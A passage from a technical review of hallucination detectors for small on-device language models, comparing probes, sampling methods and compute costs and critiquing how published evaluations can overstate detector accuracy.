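PoP then fuses the layers with a small attention calculation, which treats the 32 states as if they were 32 tokens and turns each into a vector of 64 numbers. PoP averages these vectors and adds the state from the last layer to form a fused vector. A two-layer neural network takes the fused vector, its change since the previous token and the 31 distances, and outputs a risk for the current token. To score the whole answer, PoP averages the token risks and adjusts the average with a logistic function fitted on validation data.

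Badu reports these results for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.561 |
| PoP with the layers in shuffled order | 0.583 |
| Best single layer | 0.668 |
| Only the distances between layers | 0.701 |
| Semantic entropy, five answers | 0.741 |
| Separate entailment model | 0.748 |
| Full PoP | 0.755 |

The full method scored 0.087 higher than the best single layer, which is the strongest evidence in its favour. But the test had only about 120 questions. If half the answers were wrong, the standard error of an AUROC of 0.755 would be about 0.04. That is too large to separate PoP from semantic entropy or the entailment model, and it makes the gain over a single layer uncertain too.

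The shuffling result suggests that the order of the layers matters, but Badu doesn't say whether he retrained the detector on shuffled layers. A detector trained on one order would probably do badly on another even if the order contained no information about errors.

The timing comparison has a more obvious problem: two of its figures look calculated rather than measured. On an A100, the model took 24.1 milliseconds per token without PoP and 24.4 with it, an increase of 1.2%. Badu lists 120.5 milliseconds for semantic entropy and 48.2 for the entailment model. These are exactly five and two times 24.1, which suggests they assume five and two full runs, one after another. Measured times would be unlikely to match so precisely. Semantic entropy also has to compare its five answers, and the entailment model, which takes 1.7 GB of memory, should not need exactly as long as an 8-billion-parameter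 generator.

The 1.2% for PoP itself is plausible. The fusion step takes about 25 million multiply-adds per token, or 0.3% of the model's arithmetic, and the rest of the 1.2% could come from copying states and starting the calculations. But the A100 reads memory much faster than a phone, so the percentage could be different on a phone.

A developer also couldn't build PoP exactly as Badu describes it. His equation for the fused vector adds the average of the 64-number vectors to the last layer's state, which has 4,096 numbers, and vectors of different lengths can't be added. An extra matrix that expands 64 numbers to 4,096 would solve this, but he doesn't mention one. He also says the method's central statistic is a weighted average of the distances, but the formula for the score doesn't include it.

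Badu also writes that PoP loses less than 3.5 AUROC points when transferred to other models and datasets, but his results include a loss of 4.3 points for Mistral 7B on HaluEval, a set of factual and hallucinated answers. Someone else should reproduce the main result before a developer relies on it, although none of these problems shows that it is wrong.

### How much a simple probe leaves to gain

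Complex detectors can only improve on a linear probe if the hidden states contain a pattern that the probe misses. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, looked for such a pattern in matched pairs of hallucinated and correct examples, using three datasets and three models of about 7 billion parameters. They found that one direction dominated the signal: the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups. Removing a direction $v$ of length 1 from a state means subtracting the state's component along it:

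$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

When Lee and colleagues did this, detection fell to chance. For a linear probe, this follows largely from the mathematics, because logistic regression fits best with every weight at zero once both groups have the same average. The comparison with other architectures is therefore better evidence. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve alternatives.

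The difference between the averages still isn't the best set of weights, because it ignores how much each number varies. In Lee and colleagues' tests, a detector using only one dimension did worse than one using the whole state, but shrinkage linear discriminant analysis closed about 73% of the gap. This method makes the same correction as Mahalanobis distance, with a simplified covariance matrix that is easier to estimate from limited data. They conclude that complex detectors mostly compensate for the difficulty of estimating this matrix rather than find a curved boundary.

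The LOTUS results fit this explanation. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the random forest with logistic regression, the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.81, but logistic regression was slightly better on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset. On the three smaller datasets, it usually improved when it received only 320 of the 896 numbers. Both findings suggest that it had too few labelled questions for so many weights. A developer with little data could therefore try fewer inputs or a stronger penalty before switching to a more complex classifier.

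Other comparisons gave similar results. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a neural network stayed within 0.01 AUROC of a linear probe in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found that much of the best detectors' performance on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, came from a misleading pattern in the data. Once they controlled for it, those detectors did no better than linear probes. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, a single direction also worked in models as small as 2 billion parameters, although a separate observer model processed the text.

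There are two better reasons to read several layers. The first is that the developer doesn't have to find the best one. Lee and colleagues found the signal in a band of neighbouring layers. Their LayerMix method combines layers from this band, and it matched the best single layer without anyone having to identify that layer first.

The other reason to read more than one layer is robustness to unfamiliar questions. Srey (2026) compared the inputs of different probes under matched conditions. Raw hidden states and attention features were hard to beat when the training and test data were similar, but structured and compressed features held up better when the two sets differed. The TriLens entropies are an example of such features. When Yang and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, TriLens averaged an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.74 for ICR Probe and 0.68 for SAPLMA. All four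 datasets contain short questions and answers, so these results don't show that TriLens would work on summaries or long conversations.

Lee and colleagues limit their conclusions to paired examples, and a model's own answers may contain patterns that such pairs don't. Even so, a linear probe on one layer is the right baseline. Rathmayr and colleagues' probe took less than 0.5 milliseconds, not counting the observer's forward pass, so a multi-layer detector must clearly improve on the baseline to justify even modest extra computation.

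### When a single pass is expensive

Our assistant, with 3.2 billion parameters, needs about 144 billion multiply-adds to write a 45-token answer. The table estimates how much arithmetic each detector would add, assuming 28 layers, 3,072-number states and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens:

| Check | What it reads | Extra multiply-adds | Compared with writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One layer, last token | 3,072 | Negligible |
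| LOTUS compression | Nine layers, all answer tokens | 8.5 million | 0.006% |
| DRIFT transformer | One layer, 20 question tokens | 80–600 million | 0.06–0.4% |
| PoP | All layers, all answer tokens | About 770 million | 0.5% |
| TriLens at one token | Three places in every layer | 33 billion | 23% |
| Five extra samples | Output only | 720 billion | 5 times |
| TriLens at every answer token | Three places in every layer | 1.5 trillion | 10 times |

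Most of these detectors need little computation even though they read many states. TriLens is the exception because it converts intermediate results into probabilities over the whole vocabulary. One conversion takes $3{,}072 \times 128{,}256 \approx 394$ million multiply-adds, and 84 of them take about 33 billion, roughly ten times as many as the model's forward pass for one token.

The total arithmetic depends on how many tokens TriLens reads, which Yang and colleagues don't state. They mention a limit of 32 tokens per response and a fixed rule for choosing positions, but they don't describe the rule. If TriLens reads one token per answer, it needs far less arithmetic than generating five extra samples. If it reads every token, it needs about twice as much as the samples, even though it generates no extra text.

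The delay also depends on how the software schedules the conversions. At 4 bits per weight, the vocabulary matrix takes up 197 MB. Reading it from memory for each of the 84 conversions would take about 0.28 seconds per token at 60 GB/s, compared with 27 milliseconds for the model's forward pass. The software could instead save the 84 vectors, which take up about 0.5 MB, and convert them together, reading the matrix only once. The arithmetic would take about 5.5 milliseconds at the peak speed of the Qualcomm matrix unit.

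Few phones will reach that speed. Converting hidden states into logits already took much of the time in Hao and colleagues' tests with parallel samples, and TriLens needs 84 conversions for every token it reads. Using only the residual stream would cut this to 28, but doing so lowered the average AUROC from 0.88 to 0.81 in Yang and colleagues' tests with logistic regression.

Memory for the probabilities is easier to control. Storing all 84 distributions at 32 bits per number would take 43 MB per token. Yang and colleagues calculate each distribution's entropy immediately and then discard the distribution, so they store only 84 numbers.

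Gradient-based detectors also need a lot of computation. Yang and colleagues list them among methods that use a single forward pass, although they also need a backward pass. Normal generation doesn't keep the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, so the phone would usually have to process the question and answer again first. For a 60-token question and a 45-token answer, this extra forward pass and the backward pass together take about 1 trillion multiply-adds, or seven times as many as writing the answer.

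The phone can process all 105 tokens together, so at the matrix unit's peak speed this would take about 0.17 seconds. Memory may be the bigger obstacle. Storing a 16-bit gradient for every weight would take 6.4 GB, four times the size of the 4-bit model, unless the software summarised and discarded the gradients layer by layer. A detector that needs only the gradients of the hidden states avoids this storage and about half the arithmetic of the backward pass. It would still need software that can run a backward pass, which an app that only generates text doesn't otherwise need.

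## How can a test make a detector look better than it is?

A linear probe adds almost no computation to generating an answer, so its usefulness depends on how well it detects errors. Published AUROCs for linear probes range from about 0.5 to 1.0. Much of that variation comes from how researchers chose the answers, labelled them and calculated the score.

### Who wrote the answer

A supplied-answer test takes its answers from a benchmark instead of having the model write them. For the Biden question, the benchmark might store "January 2021" as the right answer and "2020" as a wrong one. The software appends each answer to the question, runs the text through the model and saves the hidden states. This gives two test items, one right and one wrong.

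In a free-generation test, the model writes its own answer to the question. If it writes "2020", that answer is the question's only test item, and a person or a program then labels it as wrong.

Supplied answers are usually easier to classify than the model's own. Suppose the model would almost always give the correct answer, "2021". A supplied "2020" is an improbable continuation, and the hidden state may reflect the mismatch. In free generation, the model answers correctly, so the question produces no error to detect. The errors come from other questions, where the model assigns substantial probability to a false answer. A detector can therefore do well on supplied answers and badly on the model's own, which may be why SAPLMA failed in the tests by Su and colleagues.

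Testing on supplied answers is fair for a detector that checks text from another source, such as the observer model of Rathmayr and colleagues, but an assistant that checks its own answers needs to be tested on answers it generates itself.

### Near-perfect scores on supplied answers

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (June 2026), Aiersilan tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5), quantized to 4-bit NF4. The whole experiment ran on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory in four to eight hours, so it is closer to on-device conditions than most of this research.

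Each of the four datasets had 400 items, about half of them true. TruthfulQA and HaluEval supplied questions and answers, and HaluEval also included a background passage. FEVER supplied claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes. Aiersilan built the fourth set from simple facts, such as "The capital of France is" followed by "Paris" or "Berlin". The probes took the hidden state of the answer's last token as input.

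For comparison, Aiersilan calculated EigenScore from ten samples per prompt and self-consistency, the agreement between samples, from five. A fourth detector used the entropy of the last token's attention. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models:

| Dataset | Linear probe | EigenScore | Self-consistency | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.904–0.915 | 0.433–0.525 | 0.478–0.541 | 0.489–0.603 |
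| HaluEval | 0.997–0.998 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.465–0.522 | 0.866–0.941 |
| FEVER | 0.921–0.960 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.425–0.502 | 0.580–0.686 |
| Simple facts | 0.998–1.000 | 0.489–0.528 | 0.500–0.502 | 0.639–0.774 |

The sampling methods could not have distinguished right answers from wrong ones in this test. The software generated the samples from the prompt alone, so they did not depend on which answer the benchmark supplied. Suppose five samples for the Biden question disagree and have an entropy of 0.67. The items with "2021" and "2020" then both get a risk score of 0.67. When every question appears once with each label, the right and wrong answers have identical lists of scores, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The measured values scatter around 0.5.

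Aiersilan explains this mismatch and expects sampling to do better when the model writes the answers. The gap between 0.9 and 0.5 is therefore not a reason to prefer a probe to sampling.

### Two answers on opposite sides of the split

Aiersilan randomly assigned 70% of the items to training, 10% to validation and 20% to testing. This split kept the classes balanced but did not keep the two answers to a question together. If "2020" was in the test set, "2021" had a 70% chance of being in the training set.

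The effect of this overlap is hard to predict. A probe that had memorised the Biden question would wrongly give the second answer the same label as the first, so the overlap could even lower the score. Putting each question entirely in either the training set or the test set would have removed this uncertainty with no drawback.

Repeated items are a more serious problem. The simple-fact set draws on 78 facts: 30 capitals, 20 chemical elements, 20 books and 8 planets. One true and one false item for each fact would make 156 items, but the study used 400. Facts must recur, so a test item could have an exact copy with the same label in the training set. A perfect AUROC on this dataset may partly reflect memorization.

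The test sets were also small. With 40 right and 40 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03.

### When the input contains the correct answer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) studied an even easier kind of test, in which the input contains both the right and the wrong answer. They evaluated 22 detectors on six datasets, four of which they presented in this form. A detector can then score well by checking whether the response repeats the correct answer, which wouldn't be available in an application that needs a detector.

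To measure the problem, they built a control that compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight. It uses the reference answer but nothing from inside the model. On HaluEval, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98. One of their detectors, a probe on the differences between four layers, scored 0.96 on the same dataset. When the model wrote its own answers to the HaluEval questions, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.62.

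That fall is the most useful result in the paper, but the other figures need caution because some of them conflict. The paper gives the probe's supplied-answer score on HaluEval as 0.96 in one table, 0.91 in another and 0.64 in a third. It also states that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its main results include scores of 0.39 and 0.78.

The best result that Hussain and Kantarcioglu classify as free generation is also doubtful. On HaluBench, a question-answering set, both SAPLMA and their own probe reached 0.91. But the paper lists the same counts, 250 right and 250 wrong responses, for all 12 models. These counts should have varied if each model had written its own answers, so the models probably read stored responses. The text control scored 0.77 there, which suggests that wording revealed some of the labels.

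Aiersilan showed the model only one answer at a time, so the 0.98 from the text control doesn't explain the near-perfect HaluEval scores in that study, though differences in style still could.

### Length and style

The wrong answers in HaluEval come from a language model, and they tend to be longer than the right ones, according to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) by Janiak and colleagues. If the right answers were short names and the wrong ones were full sentences, a probe on the last token could separate them by detecting a full stop. That probe would fail on an assistant that always writes full sentences. Aiersilan did not test a baseline that uses only length or wording, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.998 depends on such differences.

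Length can also predict errors in free generation. Janiak and colleagues had two models answer questions from three datasets after seeing five examples, and used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer. For Mistral 7B, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.693, better than perplexity (0.635) and not far below semantic entropy (0.732). For Llama 3.1 8B, length had an average AUROC of 0.671, below perplexity (0.784).

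If length also predicts hallucination in the finished application, a detector can legitimately use it. But counting tokens requires no access to hidden states, so a white-box detector is worth building only if it predicts hallucination better than a token count does.

### Position in the text

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found a similar shortcut in models that describe images. They had six models caption 5,000 photographs and tested whether seven detectors could identify objects that the captions mentioned but the photographs didn't contain. Models tend to mention prominent objects first and make more mistakes with the small ones that come later. A baseline that used only an object's position in the caption had an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.813 for the best white-box detector.

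To test whether the detectors relied on position, the researchers deleted the sentences before an object's mention and recalculated the object's score. This moves the mention earlier in the text but also removes information. In a second version, they replaced the sentences with text unrelated to the image, which removes the information but keeps the mention in about the same place. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of position from the effect of the lost information.

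For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position accounted for 93% and 98% of the change in the scores of two detectors that add up attention weights. For two detectors that compare hidden states, it accounted for 67% and 20%. A fifth detector, which tests whether the image's hidden states alone predict the object, did not depend on position.

The researchers then asked the model to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, so that errors appeared earlier. Both attention detectors then performed at close to chance. They had also kept most of their performance when the researchers replaced the photograph with a blank grey image, although a detector that compared the caption with the picture should have failed.

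White-box detectors aren't always this close to the position baseline. For Gemma 4 E4B, the baseline scored 0.722 and the best detector scored 0.802. But attention-based detectors for text could have the same weakness. As an answer gets longer, attention is divided between the source document and more of the answer's own tokens, so source-attention ratios may change with position even if the answer stays accurate.

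### When the labels are wrong

Free generation avoids the problems of supplied answers, but someone or something has to label what the model wrote. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, the score is

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

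A common rule counts an answer as correct if its score is at least 0.3. Janiak and colleagues give examples where this rule fails. One model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it came out in 1813. The 12-word reply shares one word with the reference, "1813", so it scores 2/13 ≈ 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. Another model claimed that a television season had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". This answer scores 2/4 = 0.5 and counts as correct.

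With a one-word reference, every answer of six or more words has a ROUGE score below 0.3, even if it is correct. The label then depends largely on length, so a detector that responds to length looks excellent. In one test, Mistral 7B answered questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, without seeing examples first. Only 7.8% of its answers counted as correct under ROUGE, compared with 39.0% under the judge model. Used as a detector, answer length had an AUROC of 0.934 with ROUGE labels and 0.634 with the judge's.

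With better labels, perplexity's score on the same answers fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper describes this as a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower figure, and the drop relative to the original score is 31%. Better labels don't always lower a score. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, perplexity's score rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people label each of 200 Mistral answers. They agreed with 74% of the judge's hallucination labels but only 40% of ROUGE's. The researchers chose the answers to highlight disagreements between the judge and ROUGE, so these figures exaggerate how often either is wrong on typical answers.

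A judge model can still distort a test. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and in one setting Llama declined to answer 924 of 4,150 questions. A detector could therefore score better by flagging answers like "I don't know", which aren't false statements.

Exact match, another common rule, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference after minor clean-up, such as removing punctuation. It would reject the sentence about Jane Austen. It would also reject "elevation" as an answer to what a topographic map shows if the reference is "relief".

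Labelling errors unrelated to the detector's score make a good detector look worse. If a share $a$ of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and a share $b$ of those labelled right are actually wrong, the measured AUROC is

$$A' = 0.5 + (1-a-b)(A-0.5).$$

If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as 0.82. Poor labels can even hide the signal completely, as Mittal and Mittal found on TruthfulQA, where four detectors that worked on TriviaQA scored close to chance. Labelling errors raise scores only when they correlate with something the detector also picks up, such as length.

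### Choices made on the test data

A researcher who tries every layer on the test set and reports the best one gets a score that is partly due to luck. Suppose a model has 33 sets of hidden states and none contains any signal about hallucination. On 80 test items, each probe's AUROC would vary around 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.065. If the 33 results were independent, the best would average about 0.63. Neighbouring layers usually give similar results, so the real bias is smaller.

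Aiersilan reports the AUROC of whichever layer scored best, apparently on the test data. The layer could have been picked on the 40 validation items in each dataset instead. However, Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02, so this choice explains little of the high scores.

Using the test data to decide whether high or low scores indicate hallucination can also make a detector look better than it is. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.27, reversing its scores gives 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report such a case for a detector that measures how much hidden states vary between samples. On TruthfulQA, the hidden states varied less for wrong answers than for right ones, which they attribute to myths that the model repeats confidently. On HaluBench, the same detector scored 0.82 without reversal.

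A developer has to choose the detector's direction before knowing which answers are correct. One who set this detector up on HaluBench and then used it on questions like those in TruthfulQA would mostly flag correct answers as hallucinations. Choosing the direction after seeing the results improves even a useless detector's score. With 80 test items, the better of its two directions averages about 0.55.

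Some errors in a test are easy to find by running it on data that should give a chance score of 0.5. In *The Detectability Gap* (2026), a study of models that write by refining a noisy draft in steps, shuffling the labels reduced detection to chance, and replacing the detector's inputs with random numbers gave results within 0.06 of chance.

These checks can expose programming errors, but they don't detect shortcuts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector had an AUROC of 1.00 on HaluEval, which they attribute to the answers in the input. With shuffled labels it scored 0.50, as a sound detector would.

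### Transfer to other languages and topics

Even a careful test can overestimate performance if all its questions come from the same dataset as the training data. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, published in July, tested whether detectors still work in another language. Six models wrote answers to 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation, and GPT-4o labelled them. A small neural network then estimated the risk from changes between layers, attention and token probabilities. The table shows its AUROC:

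| Model | Arabic to Arabic | English to Arabic | English to English | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.673 | 0.660 |
| Allam (7B) | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.699 | 0.573 |
| Aya (8B) | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.829 | 0.573 |
| Ministral (8B) | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.715 | 0.664 |
| Silma (9B) | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.700 | 0.439 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.698 | 0.597 |

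Each column heading gives the training language first. For Phi-4-mini, the only phone-sized model, changing the language made almost no difference. For Silma, a model optimised for Arabic, the detector did worse than guessing in both directions. Alansari and colleagues suggest that models with more balanced multilingual training represent the two languages more similarly.

For the transfer tests, the researchers rescaled each language's features using the whole test set. This requires no labels, but a phone app would have to collect a batch of answers in the new language before it could score any of them.

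They also moved detectors from the Arabic TruthfulQA questions to HalluScore, another Arabic question set. For four of the six models, the transferred detector beat one trained on HalluScore itself. The detector's score rose from 0.570 to 0.718 for Phi-4-mini and from 0.798 to 0.865 for Aya. But nearly all the answers to HalluScore were wrong. The F1 scores imply that only about nine of Phi-4-mini's 206 test answers and twelve of Aya's were right, so a few answers could change these results considerably.

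Detectors seem to transfer best between datasets whose questions and answers have a similar form. That would explain why TriLens and Tan and colleagues' probes transferred between sets of short questions, while Mrykhin and Malykh's probes failed to transfer between trivia, maths and medicine.

Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their layer-difference probe on each of six datasets and tested it on the other five. In 21 of the 30 combinations, the AUROC was within 0.05 of chance, and the best was 0.725. The probe also scored below 0.5 on three datasets when it was trained and tested on the same one, so transfer doesn't explain all of these failures.

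### What a convincing test needs

For an assistant that checks its own answers, a convincing test has to meet at least these conditions:

- The model writes the answers itself, at the bit width and with the kind of prompt that the application will use.
- People check a random sample of the labels, and the researchers publish the error rate. Refusals count separately from false answers.
- All versions of a question, including paraphrases and translations, stay on the same side of the split.
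- The researchers fix the layer, the direction of the score and the threshold before they look at the test results.
- Perplexity, answer length and a classifier that reads only the text serve as baselines on the same answers. A detector that scores individual words also needs a position baseline.
- At least one test set differs from the training data in topic and answer format, and the tests cover every language the application supports.
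- There are enough right and wrong answers to support the comparison. At an AUROC of 0.80, 40 of each give a standard error of about 0.05, and 500 of each give 0.014.

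## Which cheap signals work on small models?

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, meets several of these conditions and includes a phone-sized model, Llama 3.2 3B. The models write their own answers, and every detector scores the same answers against the same labels. The 17 datasets cover question answering, summaries, maths, code and tool use. The results show which signals a small model contains, but the models ran on data-centre processors, so the benchmark doesn't measure how fast a phone could read those signals.

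For each dataset, Li and colleagues used 60% of the questions for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. Detectors that compare answers got five samples per question. The table gives the average AUROC over all 17 datasets for a selection of the 16 detectors:

| Detector | What it reads | Llama 3.2 3B | Three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.755 | 0.742–0.757 |
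| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.745 | 0.733–0.784 |
| PRISM | Hidden states, with a guiding prompt | 0.719 | 0.689–0.783 |
| Lexical similarity | Words shared by the samples | 0.692 | 0.609–0.653 |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | 0.672 | 0.697–0.718 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.664 | 0.648–0.732 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | 0.635 | 0.622–0.778 |
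| Semantic entropy | Meanings of the samples | 0.621 | 0.584–0.603 |
| CCS | Hidden states for two contrasting inputs | 0.567 | 0.574–0.604 |

MIND and SAPLMA, which both feed hidden states to a small neural network, beat perplexity by 0.08 to 0.09 on the 3-billion-parameter model. MIND's score hardly changes with model size, so there's no sign that small models lack the signal it uses. But the benchmark's version of MIND was trained on the judge model's labels, as SAPLMA was, so its result doesn't show that the original method's automatic Wikipedia labels would work as well.

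Reading hidden states gave no advantage on average. The eight white-box detectors averaged 0.659, slightly below the 0.665 of the five gray-box ones. Five of the eight did worse than perplexity. The three that did better were all trained on correctness labels, but so was ICR Probe, which averaged only 0.587.

Two of the low scores may be due more to the implementation than to the method. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, which used ten samples and mostly larger models. Li and colleagues used five samples and a different entailment model, and they weighted each sample by the probability of its whole text. If two samples with different meanings have total log-probabilities of −20 and −25, the first gets 99.3% of the weight and the entropy is only 0.04, compared with 0.69 for equal weights. Gaps this large are common in long answers, which may be why semantic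 entropy scored 0.516 on maths.

The paper describes the semantic entropy probe inconsistently. One table lists semantic entropy as the probe's training signal, but the implementation notes describe a logistic regression trained on correct and hallucinated answers. The 0.635 result may therefore not be for the method that Kossen and colleagues proposed.

### The best detector depends on the task

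For Llama 3.2 3B, five different detectors came first in at least one of the eight task groups:

| Task | MIND | SAPLMA | Perplexity | Lexical similarity | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (8 datasets) | 0.784 | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.710 | MIND |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.629 | 0.703 | 0.621 | 0.573 | SAPLMA |
| Summaries | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.579 | 0.607 | SelfCheckGPT with entailment, 0.700 |
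| Maths (2 datasets) | 0.790 | 0.765 | 0.666 | 0.688 | MIND |
| Science theorems | 0.810 | 0.786 | 0.513 | 0.666 | MIND |
| Code (2 datasets) | 0.655 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.719 | Self-evaluation, 0.774 |
| Tool use | 0.880 | 0.858 | 0.658 | 0.661 | MIND |
| Multilingual reading | 0.751 | 0.680 | 0.791 | 0.754 | SAR, 0.803 |

Perplexity came close to SAR on the multilingual set without using any samples. SAR combines the probabilities of several samples with how similar they are to each other. The questions in that set are multiple-choice and the prompt asks only for the letter, so perplexity measures little more than the model's confidence in one token, and varied wording can't distort it.

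The question-answering average combines datasets with very different results. Perplexity and SAPLMA had similar AUROCs on TriviaQA (0.831 and 0.827), but on TruthfulQA perplexity fell to 0.558 while SAPLMA reached 0.752. Models may repeat TruthfulQA's misconceptions with high confidence, so this gap fits the earlier evidence that hidden states can reveal some confident errors.

Nearly every method did badly on summaries. SAPLMA's 95% confidence interval there was 0.484 to 0.650, so it may have done no better than chance. The entailment version of SelfCheckGPT did better, but it needs extra sampled responses and a second model.

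ICR Probe did poorly, but a simpler attention-based detector looks more promising. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) measures how far each attention head's weights are from equal, averages this over the answer and trains a linear probe on the results. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.835 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.846 for Qwen3 4B and 0.835 for Mistral 7B, so it worked at least as well on the two smaller models as on the 7B one. These are validation results with labels from string matching. Perplexity also scored about the same on TriviaQA in OpenHalDet. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the attention probe reached 0.804 for the Llama model, compared with 0.640 for perplexity in OpenHalDet. The two tests used different answers and labels, so a direct comparison is needed to confirm an advantage of that size.

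### What the detectors cost on the same model

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors with Llama 3.2 3B on an H800, a data-centre GPU. They used up to 100 examples from each of four datasets: ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science), CoQA (conversations about a passage), GSM8K (maths) and MBPP (code). The second column of the table includes the time to obtain the detector's inputs, and the third covers only the final calculation:

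| Detector | Time for up to 100 examples | Scoring time per example | Extra tokens generated per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 s | 0.06 ms | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 s | 0.76 ms | 0 |
| SAR | 5.1 s | 56 ms | 224 |
| MIND | 84 s | 4.4 ms | 0 |
| Self-evaluation | 174 s | 0.20 ms | 68 |
| Lexical similarity | 435 s | 5.6 ms | 224 |
| Semantic entropy | 444 s | 74 ms | 224 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 453 s | 0.87 ms | 224 |

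SAR's time of 5.1 seconds probably leaves out generating the five extra answers it needs per question, because the software reused stored samples. That would explain why SAR looks nearly as fast as perplexity. With sampling included, it should take about as long as the other methods that use five samples.

By contrast, MIND's 84 seconds seem to include generating the answer, which an assistant has to do anyway. Generating five samples takes about 435 seconds, so generating one answer should take about 87. MIND's own training and scoring took only 0.5 seconds.

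The semantic entropy probe's time includes sampling for its training labels. On the phone, the probe would cost about as much as SAPLMA.

Even for perplexity, most of the 4.5 seconds goes to preparation, because the formula takes 0.06 milliseconds per answer. An app that records the probabilities during generation would avoid most of that preparation.

The ratio of about 100 to 1 between sampling and perplexity in the table is specific to the software used, which ran inefficiently on a powerful GPU. It generated about 22,400 tokens (224 for each of 100 examples) in 435 seconds, or about 52 tokens a second. In tests by Tummalapalli and colleagues, the iPhone 16 Pro reached 40 tokens a second in its fastest run, with a model half the size. For our 4-bit assistant on a phone with 60 GB/s of memory bandwidth, the same samples would take at least ten minutes one after another, or two minutes with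 all five for each question decoded in parallel.

### How many labels a probe needs

The timing runs also show what happens to probes with too little training data. With at most 100 examples per dataset, the usual split leaves about 60 for training and 20 for testing. The next table compares the average AUROCs from these runs with the full-data averages for the same four datasets:

| Detector | Learns from labels | Up to 100 examples per dataset | Full data |
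|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.583 | 0.725 |
| MIND | Yes | 0.629 | 0.725 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.682 | 0.701 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.773 | 0.673 |
| Lexical similarity | No | 0.768 | 0.698 |
| SAR | No | 0.848 | 0.704 |

SAPLMA's network has roughly 800,000 weights, far too many to fit with 60 answers. But part of its drop could be chance. Perplexity needs no training, yet its AUROC was 0.100 higher in the small runs, which shows that 20 test answers per dataset are too few to measure AUROC accurately. All the detectors scored the same few answers, so an easy set could have raised several of them together. SAPLMA's drop is more convincing because the detectors that needed no training rose on those same answers.

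A few hundred labels can be enough to train a useful probe. The TruthfulQA test set had 154 answers, which implies about 460 for training. With that many, SAPLMA and MIND both reached 0.75 on Llama 3.2 3B. Their confidence intervals were wide (roughly 0.67 to 0.82), but neither overlapped perplexity's interval of 0.46 to 0.64.

A probe trained on several thousand labels can perform nearly as well as sampling. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, four of which had at most 4 billion. They trained probes on 4,000 questions per dataset, tested them on 1,000 others and used an 8-billion-parameter judge to produce the labels. On TriviaQA, a probe trained on correctness averaged 0.771, compared with 0.804 for semantic entropy from 32 samples. On an open-ended version of MMLU, a set of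 exam questions, the probe scored slightly higher than semantic entropy, at 0.679 compared with 0.663.

Phillips and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the prompt alone how much the sampled answers would vary in meaning. Training needed no correctness labels, but it required 128,000 sampled answers to 4,000 questions. The network scored 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.623 on MMLU, so the correctness labels were useful.

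A probe needs more labels when it has more to learn. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (2026) tested a linear probe on attention features in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.936 after training on 50 correct and 50 hallucinated tokens. With 500 of each, it was within 1.3 points of its best result, and with 2,000 there was no measurable difference. The labels were for single tokens and the questions were about objects in photographs, so a probe for factual answers from a text model may need more labels.

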